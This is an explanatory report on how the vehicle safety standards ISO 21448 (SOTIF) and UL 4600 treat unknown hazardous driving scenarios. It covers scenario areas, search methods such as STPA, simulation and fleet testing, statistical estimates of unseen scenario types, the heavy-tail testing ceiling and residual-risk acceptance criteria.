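# How ISO 21448 (SOTIF) and UL 4600 handle unknown unsafe driving scenarios

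## What the two standards cover and what force they have

ISO 21448 and UL 4600 are safety standards for vehicles that do some or all of their own driving. ISO 21448 is published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, and UL 4600 by UL Standards & Engagement, an American standards developer. Both cover a danger that older car safety standards left out, which is that a vehicle can behave dangerously even when nothing in it has broken. This happens when its designers did not foresee a situation or when its sensors and software cannot cope with it. Under both standards, the manufacturer's task includes dealing with situations that nobody on the design team has thought of.

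The definitions in ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) include an example of a car on a highway with automatic emergency braking, a system that applies the brakes when it detects an imminent collision. The system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. No hardware has failed, and the software runs as its programmers wrote it.

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, offers little help with unknown unsafe scenarios because it deals with functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers who follow it assume that the function is safe as intended. They look for random hardware failures and systematic faults, such as software bugs, and try to prevent or control them. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, write that ISO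 26262 covers the risk from parts that depart from their specification, while ISO 21448 covers the risk from the specification itself. This distinction is slightly too simple, since the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 also covers limits in how well the parts perform. ISO concedes that such shortcomings could be considered systematic faults in the sense of ISO 26262, but treats them separately because they call for different remedies.

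ISO 21448 aims at the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which it defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies of the intended function or its implementation. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and it is unreasonable when people judge it unacceptable in a certain context "according to valid societal moral concepts". The definition gives no numerical threshold, so the manufacturer sets one, in figures or in words, as an acceptance criterion.

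### From insufficiency to harm

A functional insufficiency is a gap in the specification, or a limit in performance, that can contribute to hazardous behaviour. ISO's example of a gap is an uncommon road sign that is missing from the specification, so the system cannot process it properly. Performance limits include sensor range and onboard computing power. In the braking case, the insufficiency is perception that is not accurate enough. A developer may or may not know about an insufficiency, and it can be present in a car for a long time without having any effect.

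A triggering condition is a specific condition in a scenario that activates the insufficiency and sets off the system's reaction. For the braking car, this is whatever made that sign, on that stretch of road, look like a vehicle. Foreseeable misuse can count too, as when a driver switches on a highway function in a town and the car misses a stop sign. The immediate result is usually a wrong output from one element, such as a false label on a camera image. Whether the error spreads depends on the design. If the car brakes based on the camera alone, the camera has what the standard calls a single-point insufficiency. If the car brakes only when a radar also detects a vehicle, the false label has no effect unless the radar is wrong too.

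Once the error reaches the vehicle as a whole, the result is hazardous behaviour, in this case braking for no reason. The 2022 edition never defines this term. Putze and colleagues point out that defining it with the standard's own terms would be circular, because the definitions of hazard, triggering condition and functional insufficiency all build on hazardous behaviour. They propose to take "hazard" in its general sense, as a potential source of harm, and to count as hazardous any behaviour that can lead to one. Behaviour here includes omissions. In their example, plates of ice lie on top of a truck ahead of an automated car. The car's sensors can observe the truck's load only in part, so the car does not adjust its distance, and this omission is the hazardous behaviour.

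A hazard such as needless braking leads to a hazardous event only in a scenario where it can cause harm, such as when a truck is close behind rather than on an empty road. Both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 define harm as injury or damage to people's health, which excludes damage to property. Harm follows if nobody gets the event under control in time. A second kind of misuse leaves the driver unable to do so. For example, a driver who has fallen asleep while an assistance system steers did not cause the system's error but cannot correct it.

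The probability of harm therefore depends on several factors. ISO 21448 inherits three from ISO 26262: severity, controllability (whether the people involved can still avoid the harm) and exposure (how often the vehicle is in circumstances where the hazard could cause harm). Putze and colleagues point out that the 2022 text adds a fourth, occurrence, which appears in its figures but is described only in a note. Occurrence is the probability of meeting the triggering condition, and is easy to confuse with exposure. For example, how often a truck is close behind is exposure, while the probability of meeting a sign that looks like a car is occurrence.

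Machine learning makes rare situations harder to deal with. The introduction to ISO 21448 mentions it as an area where perception errors and lack of robustness are particularly relevant, and a separate specification, ISO/PAS 8800, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles at more length. Part of the difficulty comes from frequency-weighted training, which minimises average error over collected data, so each kind of situation counts in proportion to how often it appears. A rare situation adds little to the average, so training does little to reduce errors on it, however bad the resulting crash would be.

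### Editions and revisions

Work on ISO 21448 began in 2016. ISO published the first version, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), in January 2019 as a Publicly Available Specification, a provisional type of document, and has since withdrawn it. Its original scope was modest. According to its abstract, it was intended especially for emergency braking and similar interventions, and for driver assistance at levels 1 and 2 on a common scale that runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a vehicle that drives itself everywhere). At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road; from level 3 upwards the system monitors the road.

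The full standard followed in June 2022 and extended the scope to levels 1 to 5. It also revised the definitions to clarify the hazard model and added a clause on what manufacturers do after customers start using the function.

A second edition of ISO 21448 is under way, but the 2022 edition remains the valid one. DIN's *Road vehicles*, a project entry at the German standards institute, dates the project's start to 14 October 2025. The entry for the new draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* lists a working draft study, an early stage, opening on 3 July 2026. The scope in that entry repeats the 2022 wording, so it does not show what will change.

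UL has revised UL 4600 more quickly. It published the first edition in April 2020 and the second on 15 March 2022. The third came a year later and added autonomous trucks, mainly through trucking examples, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The American National Standards Institute's web store still lists that third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), as the most recent. A technical committee with nearly 40 voting members continues to work on the text, but UL Standards & Engagement mentions no update after 2023 when writing about a 2026 bill in Congress.

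### Activities on one side, an argument on the other

ISO 21448 and UL 4600 are different kinds of standard. The clauses of ISO 21448 describe the work to be done in a development project, in order from start to finish. The team specifies and designs the function (Clause 5), identifies hazards and sets acceptance criteria (6), looks for insufficiencies and triggering conditions (7), modifies the function (8) and plans its tests (9). It then evaluates known scenarios (10) and unknown ones (11), a division based on the standard's four scenario areas. Clause 12 covers the decision to release the vehicle, and Clause 13 covers its operation on the road.

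Each of these nine clauses opens with objectives and closes with work products, the documents in which the team shows that it has met the objectives. The objectives are binding, and most of the rest is guidance, so two manufacturers could both conform after quite different amounts and kinds of testing.

UL 4600 leaves the development process open and focuses on the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The standard specifies topics the argument must address, including risk analysis, testing, data integrity, the validation of machine learning, interaction with people and the whole life cycle of the vehicle. UL states that the standard has no pass/fail criteria for safety, sets no acceptable level of risk and offers no benchmark for road tests of prototypes. The third edition describes its requirements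 as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case, and design teams have to extend its lists of prompts to suit their own vehicle. An assessor can therefore find that a topic is missing or an argument is badly made, but the standard gives no figure that a vehicle must meet. Both the company and an independent party assess conformance.

The scopes partly overlap. UL 4600 assumes that no human supervises the driving, and UL excludes driver vigilance and driver responsibility from the standard's scope. The car that braked for a road sign therefore falls under ISO 21448 but not UL 4600 as long as a human is driving. A robotaxi that made the same mistake would fall under both, and its maker could use the two standards together. UL 4600 permits conformity with ISO 26262 and the 2019 version of ISO 21448 without requiring either, and the work products from one standard can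 serve as evidence in the safety case for the other.

### Legal force

ISO 21448 and UL 4600 are standards, not laws, so any legal force they have comes from regulations that refer to them. A growing number of rules also use a safety-case approach, without necessarily depending on either standard.

The most direct reference to ISO 21448 is in UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping systems. The regulation has been in force since 22 January 2021, and United Nations (2020) treaty records list 57 parties. Amendments in force since 4 January 2023, which UNECE's *UN R157* (2022) summarises, raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added lane changes. The European Union has said it intends to make the regulation compulsory there. Putze and colleagues quote a clause from the regulation that requires the auditors and assessors who check the vehicle to be competent in ISO 21448, among other things.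 They conclude that a safety case compliant with ISO 21448 is essential for meeting the regulation, but the clause by itself hardly supports that conclusion. An assessor trained in ISO 21448 will presumably look for what it describes, but the clause does not require the manufacturer to conform to it.

Germany goes further by requiring a safety assessment that matches the state of the art, under its ordinance on the approval and operation of vehicles with autonomous driving functions (AFGBV). Putze and colleagues (2023) interpret compliance with ISO 21448 as sufficient to meet this requirement. A manufacturer could in principle satisfy the ordinance another way, but following the standard is the safest route.

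Much broader UN rules are about to take effect. On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global requirements for fully automated driving systems. The forum voted twice on identical rules because two international agreements exist side by side (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). Under the 1958 agreement, the rules form a new UN Regulation, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) as number 185, and manufacturers will be able to sell a vehicle produced in one member country in the others without further controls. The United States, Canada and China do not belong to that agreement. They voted for the rules as a Global Technical Regulation under the 1998 agreement, which does not provide this mutual recognition.

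Reports disagree about when the rules start to apply. Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a reprint of a UN News story, gave "roughly one month", while the secretary of the responsible working party told the news agency AFP to expect January 2027. The later date is more credible for the regulation under the 1958 agreement, because the European Commission (2025) describes a six-month period in which countries can object to a new UN regulation. Regulation 157 followed the same calendar, from adoption on 24 June 2020 to entry into force the next January. In early December 2026, Regulation 185 is therefore adopted but not yet in force. The Global Technical Regulation has no automatic effect. Each country decides through its own procedures whether and how to implement it, and in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley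 thought the United States almost certainly would not.

These rules resemble UL 4600 more than conventional vehicle regulation. According to the session report in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The manufacturer has to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. Sidley found no quantitative performance requirement in the draft, so putting a figure on "unreasonable" is a difficulty in the law as well as in the standards.

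As of March 2026, according to Sidley, the United States had no federal regulation specific to automated driving systems. The BUILD America 250 Act (H.R. 8870) would introduce one for heavy trucks, buses and other commercial vehicles, but not for most robotaxis. According to Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act*, the Department of Transportation would issue a safety standard, and the manufacturer would use a safety case to certify its own compliance, arguing that the vehicle is at least as safe as one with a human driver.

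The bill is not law and will probably not become law in its present form. Despite its title, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes only a 62 to 2 committee vote on 22 May 2026. By 6 November the full House had not debated or voted on the bill, and Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, thought it unlikely to do so before the new Congress in January, when unpassed bills lapse. The likely next chair of the committee wants to use the text as a starting point in 2027, which Davis opposes. A broader companion proposal, the SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 7390), was still awaiting agreement in another House committee in June.

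UL Standards & Engagement, which publishes UL 4600 and so has an interest in its adoption, presents the standard as a ready way to build the safety case that the BUILD Act would require. Some companies already build safety cases without that requirement. Gatik, which runs autonomous delivery trucks for retailers such as Walmart and Kroger, bases its own on UL 4600.

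## Sorting scenarios and searching for the unknown ones

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they make the vehicle behave hazardously. This gives four areas, which ISO numbered in the 2019 text:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The 2019 text uses "safe" and "unsafe" where the 2022 edition uses "not hazardous" and "hazardous". In both, the label applies to a scenario and a vehicle together, so a road sign that makes one car brake for no reason may be harmless to another.

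If nobody at the manufacturer has come across such a sign, the scenario is in Area 3. When a test driver reports the false braking, the scenario moves to Area 2, although the car is as dangerous as before. It reaches Area 1 only when engineers improve the function or restrict its use. A successful search therefore makes Area 2 larger for a while. Scenarios can also move back, because new features tend to bring new unintended behaviour. Under the 2019 text, teams retest every release under the conditions that have already caused hazardous behaviour.

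The 2019 scheme includes Area 4 only for completeness, but the area matters more to the people doing the search. They cannot tell an Area 3 scenario from an Area 4 one until they have tried it, so they spend much of their time on scenarios that turn out to be harmless.

### Number of scenarios and amount of risk

The two editions differ on what the size of an area represents. ISO's 2019 text suggests thinking of it as the proportion of scenarios in that area. It then calls Area 3 "the risk of the unknown" and asks teams to shrink it as far as they can without unacceptable effort. This treats a smaller area and a lower risk as the same thing.

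Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) note in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* that, in the 2022 edition of ISO 21448, the size of a scenario area now represents the number of scenarios in it, not the risk they pose. The safety argument also has to consider how severe the harm would be and how probable each scenario is.

Area 3 can shrink much more than the risk it poses. In a hypothetical case, it holds 1,000 hazardous scenarios. Ten of them each cause a serious injury once in 100 million kilometres, and the other 990 each do so once in 100 billion kilometres. The ten account for 91% of the injuries, so a team that finds and fixes the other 990 shrinks the area by 99% but reduces the risk by only 9%.

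The number of scenarios also depends on how finely someone describes them. A pedestrian crossing the road at 2 to 6 km/h is one scenario, or several thousand if each speed counts separately. A claim that Area 3 has become small therefore means little without the rule for counting scenarios.

The goal for Area 3 also changed. The 2019 edition limited the goal by effort. The 2022 edition, as quoted by Reichenbächer and colleagues, requires the manufacturer to have evidence, "with sufficient confidence", that the risk from unidentified dangers meets its acceptance criteria. A team that searched hard until its money ran out could have met the 2019 goal, but without this evidence it would not meet the 2022 goal.

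### Three meanings of "unknown"

Neither edition clearly separates known scenarios from unknown ones. Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023) point out in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* that there is no objective definition and that each manufacturer or testing body may have its own database of known scenarios. "Unknown" also covers at least three different gaps: an unlisted condition, an untested combination of listed conditions, and an undiscovered weakness in the system.

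Putze and colleagues' example of plates of ice on a truck can illustrate all three. In their full version, the car has two functional insufficiencies. It has only a partial view of the load, and its specification includes a poor evasive manoeuvre for falling loads. When the ice comes off, the car may swerve towards a vehicle in the next lane, or swerve so violently that it rolls over or meets oncoming traffic.

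A scenario can be unknown because the team never listed one of its conditions, such as ice on a truck's roof. A team working from the sample list of factors in ISO's 2019 text could easily miss this one. The list includes accumulated snow, trucks and a "peculiar vehicle", but no loads and nothing that falls off another vehicle. ISO states that the list is not comprehensive, so the omission does not breach the standard.

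The team now adds falling ice to its list and tests it on a straight, dry road with nothing alongside. The car swerves into the empty lane and passes the test. Nobody has tested falling ice with a motorcycle in that lane, although motorcycles are also on the list. The sample list has eight groups of factors, and choosing only one entry from each gives about 22 million combinations.

In another test, the truck is far enough ahead for the car to brake in time, so the car never uses the evasive manoeuvre and the test doesn't reveal the fault in it. Falling ice is now a known condition with a good test result, but the faulty manoeuvre is still in the specification. A different event, such as a ladder falling from a van, could trigger it later.

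Adding falling ice to the list doesn't help with the ladder, but correcting the manoeuvre would help with both. Searching only for new conditions can therefore take a long time without finding the common cause.

### Prompts and the expectation of surprise in UL 4600

UL 4600 approaches unlisted conditions through prompts, which are items a team has to consider when it builds its safety case. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, who wrote the original proposal for the standard, explains the approach in *The UL 4600 Guidebook* (2022) and describes the standard as an umbrella that keeps things from being missed. Through prompts, a team can use what other people have learned. A team in a warm country may never think of ice falling off a truck, but one prompt about objects coming off other vehicles would probably be enough to make it consider that hazard.

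Koopman does not expect any list, including a list of prompts, to be complete. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) criticise the terminology of industry safety standards for focusing on specifically identified hazards and assuming that a human supervises the driving. Without a driver, the vehicle itself has to cope with an open world, where new kinds of situations keep arising, so a safety case under UL 4600 needs maintenance for as long as the vehicles are in use.

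In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman gives two reasons why new surprises keep appearing. The world contains a great many odd things, such as a stop sign for crossing jet fighters at a naval air station. Ordinary things also combine in ways that change what a driver should do. A car should stop for a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, let the person cross, and then proceed. But if a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. Any good set of training data will include people, poles and stop signs, but the right response here depends on whether the pole is fixed in the ground.

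Koopman defines an edge case as something under-represented in the system's training data, even if it is common on the road. So a developer can know that people wear yellow raincoats (the condition, in the terms used above) without knowing that the car does not recognise them (the weakness).

### Expert analysis

Desk analysis is the cheapest way to search for unknown scenarios. Under ISO's 2019 text, analysts start from a component's known limits and look for scenarios that would expose them. They also start from environmental conditions and look for limits that those conditions would reveal. For example, rain and snow can affect radar, and a heavy woollen coat can affect ultrasonic sensors.

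System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) makes this more systematic. It treats the vehicle as a set of control loops, in which controllers receive information from sensors and send commands to actuators or other controllers. For each command, analysts ask what would happen if it never came, was wrong, came too early or too late, or lasted too long or not long enough. They then work back to why a controller might fail in these ways.

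In *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023) tried this on a self-driving vehicle with no human on board. They considered one hazard, coming too close to a pedestrian, and two ways it could arise, failing to stop and leaving the lane. They identified 14 unsafe control actions and set aside two that involved errors by a remote human operator. The other 12 produced 103 loss scenarios, which are accounts of how a fault leads to harm. Of these, 55 could involve a functional insufficiency, while the rest were mostly hardware or communication failures that belong under ISO 26262.

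The team linked the 55 scenarios to 18 triggering conditions. One was a low sun, which can dazzle the sensors so that the car reacts too late to a person in its path. Some conditions applied to more than 40 scenarios, and a single scenario had up to 14 possible triggers.

STPA is best at finding undiscovered weaknesses, because analysts examine every link in the system, whether or not anyone suspects a problem there. They could also use it to find the ice on the roof of the vehicle ahead. Starting from the hazard of following a vehicle too closely, they would ask why the planner never commands a larger gap, then what the sensors fail to report about the vehicle ahead, and then what might be lying on its roof.

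That last step still depends on the analysts' imagination. The method also starts from a list of hazards that has to come from elsewhere. Graubohm and colleagues stress that if the analysts forget one form of hazardous behaviour, they also miss everything that would have followed from it. They reject the criticism that STPA is haphazard brainstorming, with some justification, since each step follows from the one before. But they leave open how to check that an analysis was thorough and whether the method would scale, when one hazard with two behaviours already gave them 103 scenarios.

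They also think the worked STPA example in the 2022 edition cuts the search short. It lists causal factors without first writing out the loss scenarios, which could restrict analysts to insufficiencies they already know about.

### Simulation

Simulation is well suited to testing new combinations. In constrained-random simulation, engineers set a range for each parameter and the computer picks random values within it. Birkemeyer and colleagues give the example of a car driving through a city at 20 to 60 km/h while a pedestrian crosses at 2 to 6 km/h. The 2022 edition includes this kind of search, with systematic or random variation, among its methods for evaluating unknown scenarios.

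A simulator contains only what somebody has modelled. If its trucks carry no loads, ice will never fall from one onto the car, however many times the simulation runs. Randomised input tests partly avoid this problem by altering the sensor data directly. ISO's 2019 text mentions flipped images, altered patches in an image and ghost targets in a radar signal. These tests can reveal a weakness without anyone knowing which road conditions would trigger it, so they can prepare a car for unlisted conditions as long as those conditions cause similar errors.

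Most randomly drawn runs also contain only uneventful traffic, so researchers focus the search on dangerous scenarios. According to the University of Michigan's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), a simulation in which AI-trained vehicles perform perilous manoeuvres around the car under test can reduce the required test miles by 99.99%. This helps find weaknesses in how a car reacts to bad driving, but not hazards unrelated to the simulated vehicles' behaviour, such as a low sun or a loose load.

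How well does the research on generating scenarios fit the needs of ISO 21448? Birkemeyer and colleagues looked into this in a systematic review. Their search produced 892 articles, or 779 without duplicates, of which 159 were relevant. They sorted the methods into five groups:

- Data-driven methods, the most common, reconstruct or vary scenarios recorded on real roads. The result is realistic but depends heavily on what the recordings contain.
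- Optimisation-based methods look for the worst case, for instance by shrinking the space in which the car can drive. They mostly yield hazardous scenarios, some of them unknown.
- Combinational methods assemble scenarios from small building blocks and can reach all four areas.
- Expert-based methods mainly give known hazardous scenarios, and they do not scale.
- Purely random methods hardly appear in the literature.

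The review concludes that no existing approach complies with the standard as it stands, because a manufacturer needs scenarios that both cover the operational design domain and provoke hazardous behaviour, and none of the approaches did both. The automated approaches also each left out some elements likely to matter on a real road, such as gravel, yellow lane markings, a broken bulb in a traffic light, motorbikes and snow. The 2022 edition of the standard lists 16 methods for evaluating residual risk, up from 12 in the 2019 text, but no technique for generating scenarios and no measure of whether a set of scenarios is good enough.

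The review's findings on hazardous scenarios depend on how the reviewers classified them. They had no particular car to test, so they counted a scenario as hazardous if it was built around something like a near miss. An uneventful drive behind an ice-covered truck would have counted as not hazardous, even though the car is behaving hazardously the whole time.

They mainly recommended combining techniques, and had themselves begun to build optimisation into combinational methods. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) covers later research on generating unknown unsafe scenarios to make scenario libraries more diverse and more critical.

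The newest experiments use language-based AI agents to generate scenarios. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), agents turn descriptions such as occlusion, clutter or a narrow passage into layouts for the Unity 3D simulation software. If a navigation system violates a safety boundary while running through a layout, the tool flags the layout as an Area 3 scenario and records the triggering condition. Users can also give the agents safety rules in ordinary language, such as not to go near tables, which suggests an indoor robot more than a car.

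The label "Area 3" overstates how unknown these scenarios were. Occlusion and clutter were already listed as triggering conditions, so the agents were exploring new arrangements of them. This way, they can find many more untested combinations than a human team could write by hand, along with the weaknesses those combinations expose. An agent might also propose a condition its users had not thought of, since language models are trained on a great deal of text about accidents. Showing this would require an experiment that compares the agents' proposals with a list fixed in advance.

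### Difficult routes and long drives

Driving on real roads can reveal conditions that nobody thought of, but ISO's 2019 text warns that test drives may not cover every road and that people mostly repeat a few routes. It therefore adds trips to places where perception is likely to be difficult. Teams might film at dusk and dawn, take radar over wet, salted roads and metal bridges, or pass a snowplough whose spray can blind several sensors at once. The suggested places include Naples, Bangkok, Seoul at rush hour and the bright lights of Las Vegas at night. Some of the drivers should believe they are testing the sound system, so that they drive normally.

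People choose these routes because they already suspect a problem, so the trips are good at exposing weaknesses similar to the suspected one and combinations of conditions that are common locally but rare elsewhere. The trips also find unlisted conditions by chance, which is more likely in a crowded, chaotic city. A winter trip along a freight route would be the obvious way to encounter ice on trucks, but someone would have to think of taking it.

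Long-term and fleet tests can in principle reach all three kinds of unknown. Annex C of the 2019 text describes enough testing under sufficiently random conditions as the key to exposing Area 3. The main drawback is that the test distance needed to support a claim about residual risk is often impractical. Testers can also miss an unsafe scenario when it occurs. For example, a test car may follow an ice-covered truck for an hour without any ice coming off. The car should have stayed farther back, but nothing in the log marks the hour as unusual. A partial remedy in the 2019 text is to loosen the thresholds for recording an event. If an emergency braking system logs every approach that might have become a collision, and not only those in which it would have braked, the same test distance yields many more rare events.

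Production cars could supply far more data than test fleets. Reichenbächer and colleagues, from Mercedes-Benz and the University of Tübingen, are developing a way to condense recordings from these cars. The method divides a drive into actions, such as following a car or changing lanes, and fits a curve to each vehicle's movement. Researchers can then work out how often each combination occurs and replay it in simulation. This would help estimate the probabilities that the 2022 edition calls for. But the project concentrates on how road users move, and a record of movement would not show that a truck has ice on its roof.

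All road testing tends to find the same things repeatedly. Verification and validation under the 2022 edition must cover the possible scenarios representatively. This is sensible for estimating how often something happens but inefficient for discovery, because a representative sample consists mostly of common events. A sample plan for testing emergency braking in the 2019 text devotes 65% of the data to dry weather with a clear sky and 5% to snow. Computer searches can also be repetitive. An optimiser that has found one near-collision may return slight variations of it indefinitely, since each scores almost as badly as the last. As a result, 10,000 failures found in simulation may come from only a handful of problems.

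### Estimating what nobody has seen

A team can estimate how much its search has missed without knowing what it missed. The usual tool is the Good–Turing estimate, which goes back to a 1953 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) sets out the formula and analyses its error. If *n* is the number of observations and *N*₁ the number of types that appear exactly once, the estimated probability that the next observation belongs to an unseen type is

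*N*₁ / *n*.

A type seen only once was nearly missed, so a large number of such types suggests that many others were narrowly missed.

Suppose a team logs 10,000 scenarios and sorts them into 400 types, 30 of which occur only once. The estimated probability that the next scenario will be of a new type is 30 / 10,000, or 0.3%. A car that meets 20 scenarios an hour should therefore meet a new type about every 17 hours. With so few types seen only once, chance could easily move the count of 30 by five or six in either direction. The estimate also holds only for driving like that in the log, so data collected in summer is of little use for predicting new scenarios on ice. It covers all new types, whether dangerous or harmless.

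A system that learns from data may gain little from seeing a condition only once. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the estimate by setting a minimum number of observations for each condition and estimating how much of the system's future use will involve conditions with fewer. The paper deals with sensing on small devices, but the adjustment suits driving well, since one example of an ice plate is hardly enough to teach a camera system to recognise them.

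The coupon-collector problem leads to a different estimate. The problem is to find how many coupons, received at random, it takes to complete a set. With 100 equally common coupons, the average is about 519, because the last few take so long to appear. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) treats categories of traffic scenario as the coupons. It also works backward from the size of a dataset to find the frequency above which the dataset can be said, at a chosen confidence, to include every category.

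To have a 95% chance of seeing one category that makes up 1 in 10,000 scenarios, a team needs about 30,000 independent observations. If there could be 10,000 categories that rare, it needs about 122,000 to have the same chance of seeing them all. This calculation does not cover categories rarer than the chosen frequency, whereas the Good–Turing estimate includes them in its total. Neither method works properly if the observations are not independent, such as when ten scenarios are recorded in the same traffic jam.

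Both methods depend on how people define the categories. Suppose three of the 30 single sightings are a sheet of ice, a ladder and a tarpaulin, each falling from a vehicle ahead. If someone merges them into "object falls from vehicle", that type has three sightings, and the estimate drops from 0.3% to 0.27%. If merging continues until no single sightings are left, the estimate reaches zero, although nothing on the road or in the car has changed. Any new falling object also counts as known under the merged category, even if the car can cope with a tarpaulin but not with ice.

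Coarse categories keep the work manageable but can leave out relevant conditions. Graubohm and colleagues note that ISO's list separates rain, sleet, hail, fog and several kinds of snow, while they used only rainfall, a wet road, a dirty road and a dirty vehicle. These categories were enough for trying out a method, but in a real project they would have left snow and ice out of the analysis.

*From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) proposes a taxonomy of 21 driving behaviours and combines them with road and weather conditions to form families of scenarios. It suggests that a coverage score based on these families could be one input to a safety argument, and leaves scoring of fleet logs to future work. Such a score would quickly show that a car had never merged in fog. But it could also count following a vehicle in snow as covered after thousands of kilometres behind trucks in winter,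 even if none of them included a loose plate of ice.

*Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) explains that scenario-based testing needs either a complete classification of scenarios or good reasons for leaving some classes out. Leaving classes out reduces the amount of testing, while a complete classification does not, so a developer short of time has an incentive to find such reasons.

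### The heavy tail

Even a perfect set of categories would not help if there were too many rare dangers to find. Koopman (2018) illustrated this at a NASA workshop with two imaginary worlds. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. In the first, 100 kinds of surprise each occur once every 100 million miles. In the second, 100,000 kinds each occur once every 100 billion miles.

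After a billion miles of testing in the first world, the developer has seen every kind of surprise about ten times and, with luck, has fixed them all. In the second world, the developer sees only 1% of the kinds over the same distance. Fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million to 1.01 million miles.

The argument can be taken further with a simple formula. Let there be *N* kinds of surprise, each occurring independently at a rate of λ per mile, and let engineers fix each kind perfectly the first time they see it. After *T* miles the remaining rate of surprises is

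*N*λ · e^(−λ*T*).

In the first world, a billion miles of testing reduce the rate of surprises to about one in 22 billion miles. In the second, 100 billion miles of testing would increase the average distance between surprises to only 2.7 million miles, and a tenfold improvement would take 230 billion miles. Koopman calls this limit the heavy tail safety ceiling. A heavy-tailed distribution is one in which rare events are so numerous that together they make up a large part of the total.

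Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that driving, failing and fixing may never lead to acceptable safety in such a world. A vehicle would also have to recognise when a situation is unfamiliar and stay safe without understanding it. The ceiling depends, though, on each fix removing only one kind of surprise. If thousands of kinds stem from a few weaknesses, as the ice and the ladder both did, one fix can remove many of them. Koopman partly allows for this, expecting that generalising from observed data to whole classes of unusual situations will help. However, Koopman now adds that retraining a system on an edge case does not always cure it, so a fix may also remove less than the ceiling argument assumes.

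Nobody has established which of the two worlds real traffic resembles more. The 2018 slides have a question mark after "heavy tail distribution". A developer's own records could help answer the question. A billion miles would produce about 1,000 surprises in either world. In the first, almost none would be the only one of its kind, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next surprise is of a new kind would be close to zero. In the second, about 990 would be the only one of their kind, so the estimate would be about 99%. But a developer who files all 1,000 under ten broad headings will get an estimate of zero in both worlds.

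## Setting an acceptable residual risk and the testing needed to show it

A manufacturer cannot prove that it has found every dangerous scenario, so it also has to decide how much residual risk (the risk that remains after safety measures) is acceptable.

### Screening the hazards

Under the 2022 edition, a hazard needs no further work if the team can show, with documented reasons, that the people involved could generally control the situation or that it would leave everyone unharmed. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an emergency braking system that brakes for no reason. The driver behind cannot always stop in time, and a rear-end collision can injure people, so this hazard needs further work.

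ISO 26262 also rates exposure at this stage and combines it with severity and controllability into an integrity level, which determines how strict the development has to be. ISO 21448 assigns no such level and leaves exposure out of the screening. Putze and colleagues see this as a possible step backwards and object that the standard gives no general reason for it. They also find the two questions uneven, because "controllable in general" allows a small probability of harm and "no resulting harm" allows none. No hazard could meet the second condition if it is taken literally, because a hazard by definition can lead to harm.

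Leaving exposure out of the screening has an advantage for unknown scenarios, though the complaint that no reason is stated is fair. To drop a hazard for being rare, a team would need to know how rare it is, and it has the least data on the rarest situations. Without exposure, a dangerous swerve stays on the list even if the car will seldom have another vehicle beside it.

Engineers can still consider a scenario's rarity later, when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. In one example from the annex to ISO's 2019 text, a radar mistakes manhole covers, tunnels and beverage cans for obstacles. The engineers limit how hard and how long the car can brake, and they eliminate every known false alarm except the reaction to a moving can. They accept that one because they assume a can will very rarely move in front of the car, though the example gives no figure for this.

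Under the 2019 text, a scenario can be unacceptable even when the average risk is low, if it affects a particular vehicle systematically. For example, a structure might make the car brake too hard every time it passes. The fleet as a whole might rarely encounter that structure, but a commuter could pass it twice a day. The 2022 edition, as Putze and colleagues quote it, also rules out any known scenario that could pose an unreasonable risk to specific road users. This protects people whose risk an average would hide, but only in scenarios the team has found.

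### Grounds for an acceptance criterion

Each remaining hazard needs an acceptance criterion. One example in ISO (2022) is a limit of one accident per set number of kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. Another compares an unwanted steering intervention with a gust of side wind, which drivers are known to be able to handle. The standard lists four possible grounds for a criterion and permits others.

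In the 2019 text, GAMAB (French *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good") requires that a new system's residual risk not be significantly higher than that of existing systems with similar functions and hazards. The comparison can cover all hazards together, so a manufacturer may accept more of one kind of crash in return for fewer of another.

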